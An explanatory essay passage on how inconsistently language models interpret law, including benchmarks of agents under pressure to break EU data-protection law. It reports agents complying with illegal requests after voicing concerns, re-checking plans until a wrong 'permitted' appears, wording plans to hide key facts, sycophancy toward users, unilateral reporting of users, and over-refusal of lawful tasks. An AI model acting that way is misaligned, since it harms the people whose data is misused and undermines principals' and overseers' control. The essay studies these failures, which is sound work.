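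The prompt includes ten worked examples from contested debate questions. Without it, when users sounded certain, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an answer about 25 times as often if the user favoured it. The prompt almost eliminated this difference, lowering the model's score from 1.40 to 0.02. The method also helped most models on moral disputes and on choosing the better of two texts, even though the examples came from debates.

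Simply telling a model not to be sycophantic did not work reliably, and it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. The five-step prompt also failed in some cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 already leaned slightly against the user on debate questions, and with the prompt its score fell as low as −0.37, which means it gave an answer less than half as often when the user favoured it. Gemma 3 4B still sided with the user under the prompt, scoring 0.37 when users sounded certain.

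The simpler instruction allowed only a one-word answer, so the five-step prompt may have done better partly because it gave the model room to reason. A prompt with five steps of ordinary analysis would be a fairer comparison. Bhalla and Gligorić did check that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence, but none of their three sets of questions was legal. In a legal version, the second step could have the model consider what it would conclude if the user worked for the other side.

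### Deciding one element at a time

Many legal claims have several elements. To win a negligence claim, for example, a plaintiff usually has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. A service can ask the model about each element separately and use an ordinary program to combine the answers. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar system for medical billing. The system runs a model several times, takes a majority vote on each element, and passes the results to a fixed decision tree that helps select the billing code.

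The outcome of a case can depend on whether the system votes on the final verdict or on each element. Suppose a model finds each of the four elements proved 80% of the time, independently of the others. It finds all four proved in only 41% of runs (0.8⁴), so a majority vote on the final verdict will usually favour the defendant. A separate majority vote on each element will almost always favour the plaintiff on all four, so the plaintiff will win. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, and it also arises in courts with several judges. The service should choose one method before it sees any cases, because a later choice could favour a particular party.

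Programmers can encode some rules completely. A simple limitation period needs only two dates and a length of time, and a program will calculate it the same way on every run. The Colorado statute is harder to encode. A program could deny the records to anyone who intends to use them for direct solicitation, but someone still has to decide what the applicant intends. Someone also has to judge whether the restriction goes further than necessary, which no formula can settle. Encoding the rest of the law would leave the answers to those two questions unstable, but a reader could see that the outcome depended on them.

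Asking a model to write its reasons before its verdict is a looser way to structure its judgment. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that removing the reasons made most model judges less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker models again became much less consistent, but a few of the strongest were as consistent as before or slightly more so. Better reasons also don't guarantee better verdicts. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), people rated models' reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and the ratings were almost unrelated to whether a model had predicted the court's decision.

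### Following past rulings

Common-law courts stay consistent over time by following earlier decisions. A service could do the same by storing its rulings, finding the ones most similar to each new case and adding them to the prompt. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system with recent models on requests for refunds, insurance payments and similar benefits.

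In one example, a customer wants a refund for a game nine days after buying it, because an update removed an advertised feature. The policy guarantees refunds only to people who have played for less than two hours, and this customer has played for three, so the decision is discretionary. The researchers gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash the request with three similar past cases. When the record showed that the company had refused all three, the model approved the refund in none of six runs. When the researchers changed those three decisions to approvals and left everything else the same, it approved the refund in all six runs.

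Across 65 close requests, changing the recorded decisions in this way raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 42 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 33. Less similar cases had much less influence. In a separate run, the recorded decisions moved DeepSeek's approval rate by 43 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request, but by only 9 when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Precedent should work roughly like this, with the closest cases counting most.

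Showing the model the facts of past cases without the recorded decisions had a less welcome effect. DeepSeek approved requests 26 percentage points less often after seeing three cases that deserved approval than after seeing three that deserved refusal, possibly because the current request looked weaker beside strong ones. The effect was about as large on requests that human reviewers would have approved as on those they would have refused, so it wasn't a correction of overgenerous decisions. A customer could therefore lose because the software happened to retrieve stronger claims.

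Precedent also preserves early mistakes. If a model's first ruling on a question was nearly a coin toss, every later claimant in the same position will get the same result. That is fairer than a new toss each time, and it lets people plan, but it means one unstable decision settles all the later cases. Human courts can overrule a bad precedent or explain why it doesn't apply, and a stored record needs a similar procedure, run by a person. Yao and colleagues also tried having a model re-decide each stored case before using it. This could catch wrong entries, but a model that re-decides every precedent isn't really bound by any of them.

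### Declining to pick a winner

When the runs disagree, a service can report that the case is close or refer it to a person. Suppose it runs each question 20 times and gives a verdict only if at least 18 runs agree. If the model gives its usual answer to a question 95% of the time, the service will reach a verdict about 92% of the time. If the model gives its usual answer 70% of the time, the service will reach a verdict only about 4% of the time, and it will almost never reach one on an evenly split question.

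In the Colorado case, a user would learn more from repeated runs than from a single confident essay. If the service runs the question 20 times on GPT-4o, the director of the recovery programme learns that the model favoured its usual side only 12 times. Comparing the opposing answers shows that they differ on whether the restriction goes further than necessary, which depends partly on whether local news sources already publish the same information. She then knows that the case is close, that a settlement is worth considering, and that evidence about the news sources could be worth paying for.

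The runs should include different wordings of the prompt and both orders of the arguments. Otherwise, a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt would always look certain. Unanimous runs can still be wrong or share a bias. Claude 3.5's unanimous answers were often wrong when scored against the courts' decisions.

Referring a case to a person adds cost and delay, and can also introduce bias from the order of the arguments. When Liu and colleagues had people judge debates about detective puzzles, they chose the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in debates without added rhetorical tricks, at 75% and 32%. A service that refers close cases to people should therefore have two reviewers read the arguments in opposite orders, without showing either the model's votes.

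## What unstable interpretation means for agents told to obey the law

A legal service can send a close case to a human reviewer before anyone relies on the answer, but an AI agent may not have that safeguard. An agent carries out tasks on a computer, such as sending emails, moving files or making purchases. It may decide for itself whether the next step is lawful and then take it, so if its reading of the law varies, its conduct will vary too.

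### Loyal within the bounds of the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that companies should design agents to be loyal to their principals, the people or organisations they work for, but only within the law. Such an agent refuses an illegal action even when its principal asks for it. They fear the alternative of an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would probably leave its principal worse off. They think the case is strongest in government, where they want proof that an agent follows the law before anyone deploys it.

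O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to read statutes and cases in ordinary language, keep up with changes, and consult lawyers in hard cases, whereas many earlier writers assumed that programmers would have to translate laws into computer code. An agent that had to ask a lawyer every legal question would be much less useful, so the plan depends on the model's own legal reasoning. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) also treats language models' legal abilities as a prerequisite for systems that follow the law.

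The plan also assumes that an agent's reading of a given law is consistent enough to constrain the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues support their optimism with evidence about accuracy, such as GPT-4 applying rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time on LegalBench. They don't claim that existing models are good enough, and models have improved a great deal since GPT-4. But an accuracy score doesn't measure consistency. A model that scores 82% might fail on the same 18% of questions every time, or it might have an 18% chance of failing on any question each time someone asks it.

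O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how an agent should decide what the law requires. If it relies on its own judgment, it may reach very unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide, provided it doesn't count on bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. But some rules that bind governments will probably never come before a court. The predictions may also be poor in hard cases, since the 2024 models in the split-decision experiment matched the courts only about half the time.

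### Checking a planned data transfer

Suppose a European shoe retailer asks an agent to win back customers who have stopped buying. The agent plans to send their email addresses and purchase histories to an advertising firm. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts how a company can use personal data for a new purpose, and these customers gave their addresses so that the shop could deliver their shoes. Before sending the file, the agent assesses whether the transfer is lawful. Assume the transfer is unlawful.

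The agent may get a different answer on each run. If it gets "permitted" 10% of the time, and 1,000 retailers use it for the same plan, it will send about 100 retailers' customer lists to advertisers, even though nothing distinguishes those retailers from the other 900.

The answer may also depend on how the agent describes its plan. It could ask about "the email addresses and purchase histories of 40,000 customers" or about "hashed audience data". Hashing scrambles an address, but an advertiser that holds the same address can scramble it too and match the results. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second hides the most important fact. In rewording experiments, much smaller edits have changed verdicts. An agent might choose the second description without intending to deceive anyone, because its context may by then be full of marketing language. O'Keefe and colleagues raise a version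 of this problem when they ask how anyone could distinguish a good-faith reading of the law from a rationalisation.

The principal's wishes are a third influence. If the marketing director has written that the campaign must start on Friday, that message is in the context when the agent judges whether the transfer is legal. In Christian and Mazor's invented disputes, GPT-4.1 strongly favoured whichever account belonged to the user. A lawyer can reduce this effect by wording a question neutrally, but an agent usually has a principal with a stake in the answer.

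The fourth route to failure is repeated asking. An agent that gets "forbidden" still has a goal to reach, so it may adjust the plan and check again. If each check has an independent 10% chance of wrongly returning "permitted", an agent that checks up to ten times and goes ahead at the first "permitted" has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of acting on a wrong permission. Unlike litigants who shop for prompts, an agent could do this unintentionally, just by persisting.

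For an average error rate of 10%, 65% is the worst case. If the agent always misjudged one plan in ten and never the others, the figure would stay at 10% even after ten checks. Real agents are probably somewhere in between. Checks within one conversation aren't independent either, since an earlier "forbidden" could make the agent more cautious or lead it to look for a way around the rule.

A developer can't solve this by allowing only one check, because a good agent also revises its plans and checks them again. If it removes the addresses and sends only sales totals by region, the second check should give a different answer. The revision has to be something a judge could cite as a reason for the different answer. An auditor can apply that test only with a record of every check, including the ones that went against the plan. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces a benchmark for groups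 of agents based on the record of the whole process, because a result can look compliant even when the steps behind it broke the rules.

### Who loses predictability

The retailer can't tell whether its agent will send the list, refuse, or stop halfway through the campaign. Aithos, a Dutch non-profit that tests agents against EU law, notes that liability falls on the organisation that provides or deploys the agent, not on the company behind the language model. GDPR fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

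An agent might also report its user rather than only refuse a request. Anthropic has said that its Claude Opus model might try to contact the authorities if it concluded that a user was doing something egregiously immoral. Nadeem, He and colleagues suggest in *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI* that this behaviour may come from one of Claude's published principles, which favours responses that are "less risky for humanity in the long run". If they are right, how a company's assistant interprets a vague rule could determine whether it reports the company to a regulator.

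Customers will also find it harder to predict how their data will be treated, because two shops with identical privacy notices and identical agents may treat it differently. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law could require developers to disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably they do so in tests. But a regulator would learn little from results on one set of prompts if the agent words its own questions once it is in use.

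Unstable interpretation also affects other agents. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacks an ID certifying a minimum score on a law-following benchmark. The advertising firm's agent has bought space for Friday and needs to know whether this particular list will arrive, which it can't learn from a certificate showing that the retailer's agent follows the law in 95% of tests.

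### Agents under pressure to break EU law

Aithos released LARA (Legal Assessment for Real-world Agents) in May 2026. It places a model in a simulated workplace with tools such as email and customer records, and gives it a task it can't complete without breaking a particular provision of the GDPR or the EU AI Act. In one scenario, an executive wants the agent to book a dental appointment without telling the receptionist it is an AI. A second model, the auditor, plays the user and invents the results of the agent's actions.

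The first test covered 12 models and 10 scenarios in more than 3,000 runs, or about 25 runs for each model in each scenario. Raconteur's *AI agents ‘consistently’ violate EU law* and Aithos give these averages:

| Model | Runs in which it complied |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38% |
| Mistral's model | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 9% |
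| Kimi K2.6 | 7% |

Aithos presents these rates as a way to compare models, not as a forecast of behaviour in real workplaces, because every scenario pushed the agent toward a violation and nothing in its instructions told it to obey the law. The auditor's job was to overcome the agent's resistance, and it could read the agent's internal reasoning to help it do so. The 46% rate for Claude Opus 4.7 therefore doesn't show how often it breaks the law in ordinary work.

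Three models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged each run against the text of the law. Human reviewers, including lawyers, then corrected the verdicts. The models' judgments matched the human ones in 96.7% of runs, far more than chance would produce. But if the reviewers saw the models' verdicts first, as Aithos's description suggests, they may have agreed more often than they would have working alone. The three judges were also among the models being tested.

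A more serious problem is that the judges had to interpret the law themselves, and some scenarios are less clear than a pass or fail mark suggests. No model passed the test in which a manager asks for an overview of employees' engagement based on their messages. Aithos treats this as a violation of the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work. But the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, such as a face or voice, so a lawyer could argue that reading messages falls outside the ban.

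Every model also failed the test in which an elderly customer is confused by routine notifications from her device. The agent has instructions to sell upgrades, and Claude Opus 4.7 suggested that her daughter might pay the extra €13. The suggestion is unpleasant, but the ban on exploiting vulnerable people applies only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely, and the parties could dispute whether €13 is enough. Aithos's readings may well be right, but the two tests that every model failed may be closer to hard cases than to clear prohibitions. Judges that share a broad reading of the Act would agree with each other whether or not a court agreed with them.

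*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) avoids model judges by comparing the agent's actions with a fixed list of legal and illegal choices. Its requests are harmless, and the agent can always complete them lawfully. Seven models from 2025 acted legally between 38% and 55% of the time. In one way this result is more worrying than LARA's, because nobody was pressing these agents to break the law.

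The study discards any run in which the agent didn't use the required tool, so an agent that held back because of legal doubts would get no credit. In the worst category, only about 30% of runs remained. Lichkovski and colleagues think this is probably because models respond inconsistently to requests with similar meanings. They ran each request ten times but report only averages, which don't show how consistently the agents behaved.

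Two other benchmarks found similar results. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tests whether agents respect websites' bans on scraping, the automated copying of their content. Agents given neutral prompts complied less than 5% of the time. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) reports that agents tend to put completing the task ahead of obeying American copyright law.

### Reading the law and acting on it

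None of these results alone shows that agents interpret the law inconsistently. An agent may send the customer list because it never checked whether the transfer was lawful, because it checked and reached the wrong conclusion, or because it reached the right conclusion and sent it anyway.

The low scores on ScrapeBench could easily come from agents that never checked for a ban, since a neutral prompt gives them no particular reason to look for one. GPT-5.5's behaviour in one LARA scenario is equally hard to classify. Mreža's *AI agenti aktivno ignoriraju zakone EU-a* reports that the model ranked employees for promotion without objecting. It may have judged the ranking lawful or never considered the law.

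Other runs look more like a failure to act on doubts the agent had already expressed. *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 warned a manager about assessing employees' mental state from their emails and then did it, citing the manager's authority and its instructions. In another scenario, a financial company told the agent never to disclose which partners received customers' data. Claude questioned this instruction in every run but still complied in 8% of them. Mreža describes a user who repeatedly asked Claude to rank employees by how likely they were to leave. Claude resisted at first but produced the ranking on the third attempt.

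A follow-up by Aithos, *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, gives better evidence on the difference between interpreting the law and following it. The prompt named the jurisdiction, told the agent to follow EU law, supplied the text of the provisions, and described example violations, including the test scenarios themselves. Average compliance rose from 31% to 44%, and the best model reached about 70%. Lichkovski and colleagues had found a negligible difference when they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the relevant legislation. Misreading the law can't explain most of the remaining violations in the Aithos study, because the prompt had already described the test scenarios as violations.

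Readers objected that the deployer in this study told the agent, in the same prompt, to follow the law and to do something illegal. One reader replied that this could easily happen in a company where the legal department wrote one instruction and the marketing department wrote the other. The objection is a fair criticism of the study's title, which suggests that agents broke the law on their own initiative. It matters less for the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, because their agent is supposed to refuse a principal's illegal instructions.

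The same follow-up checked whether models obeyed their own makers' usage policies. Claude Opus 4.8 broke Anthropic's policy in 2% of runs, while Grok 4.3 broke xAI's in 79%. Nobody corrected these verdicts by hand, and the policies are vague. Still, Claude's result suggests that an agent can follow written rules under pressure, perhaps when its developer has trained it on them.

A direct test would stop a simulation just before the illegal action and ask fresh copies of the same model whether the law forbids the agent's plan, say 20 times in several wordings. If all 20 answers were "forbidden" and the agent usually went ahead anyway, it would need training to act on its own legal judgment. If the answers split 12 to 8, such training would help much less, because the agent would already be acting on its reading of the law, and that reading would be unstable. None of these studies ran this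 test, so the share of violations that comes from unstable readings remains unknown.

### Most conduct is not a hard case

Defenders of the proposal can reply that an agent rarely needs to resolve a question that divides judges. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that extorts cryptocurrency from a 16-year-old and a team of military agents that assassinates a presidential candidate. No plausible reading of the law permits either act. O'Keefe and colleagues also put core criminal and constitutional law ahead of more obscure rules.

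This is a good reply, and the experiments on instability do little to weaken it, because most of them used split appeals or heavily contested contracts. Where the law had a known answer, GPT-5 followed it in every decision in Posner and Saran's test. Repeated asking is also much less dangerous when errors are rare. If an agent wrongly permits a clearly illegal action once in 1,000 checks, the chance of at least one wrong permission is only about 1% after ten checks and reaches 50% after almost 700. But nobody has measured the error rate for clear prohibitions, and software can make 700 checks quickly.

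Agents may also face hard cases more often than people do. An agent that wants the most effective campaign the law allows will drop plainly illegal plans and may pass over the safest ones because they achieve less. That leaves plans near the legal boundary, such as sending hashed addresses. The reply is therefore strongest for violent and fraudulent acts and weaker for data protection, competition or tax, where profitable conduct is often close to the legal limit.

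### Human law is uncertain too

A second reply is that people also disagree about what the law requires, and the legal system copes by punishing those who misread it and letting courts settle disputes. O'Keefe and colleagues count these procedures as an advantage of law over ethics, which has no comparable way to settle disagreements. They also don't expect perfect obedience, and are open to letting agents take some legal risks.

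The variation among human judges supports part of this reply, since a Colombian asylum applicant in Miami faced more uncertainty than most customers of a shoe shop will. But sanctions work on people partly because people fear them. A fine for the illegal transfer would fall on the retailer, which might not have known about the plan, and would affect the agent's behavior only if someone then changed the agent. An appeal would come too late for the customers, because the advertising firm would already have their addresses.

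The reply also fits badly with the reason for the proposal. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to follow the law by design largely because punishment after the fact is weak in some settings, above all in government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state. If sanctions and appeals were reliable there, the case for law-following agents would be much weaker. Where they aren't, there is little to correct the errors that an agent's unstable interpretation causes.

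Court rulings could make agents more consistent by settling open questions, provided the agents find and follow the rulings. But a mistaken ruling that people would have followed unevenly could also take effect everywhere within hours. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once, and suggest sending such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

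### Treating doubt as a reason to stop

An agent could also stop whenever it is unsure and ask a person. The retailer's agent would lose a day while a lawyer looked at the transfer, a small loss compared with a fine. This is probably the best of the three replies, and O'Keefe and colleagues already expect their agents to consult lawyers in some situations.

Telling an agent to obey the law works only if the agent knows when it is unsure, and it can't learn that from a single check. Suppose it checks whether a transfer is legal ten times and goes ahead only if every answer is "permitted". If each check independently has a 10% chance of wrongly permitting an illegal transfer, such a transfer would almost never get through. But if each check also has a 10% chance of wrongly forbidding a lawful transfer, the agent would stop about 65% of lawful transfers. A majority vote would stop far fewer,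 but voting helps little in close cases.

A business that has to approve two-thirds of its lawful transfers by hand may decide to switch the checks off. A benchmark should therefore count unnecessary refusals as well as violations, as ScrapeBench does. Otherwise an agent that refused every task would get a perfect score.

Raconteur reports that many agents in the LARA runs noted ethical concerns and that most of them went ahead anyway. They didn't treat these concerns as a reason to stop, at least under pressure from their instructions and a persistent user. A developer could have ordinary software block any transfer the model flags until a person approves it. The model would still have to flag the right transfers, but it couldn't then override the block.

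Stopping can also be unlawful. Suppose the retailer discovers that hackers have copied its customer list. The GDPR generally gives it 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. An agent that can't decide whether the breach must be reported, and waits over a long weekend for an answer, may miss the deadline and break the law.
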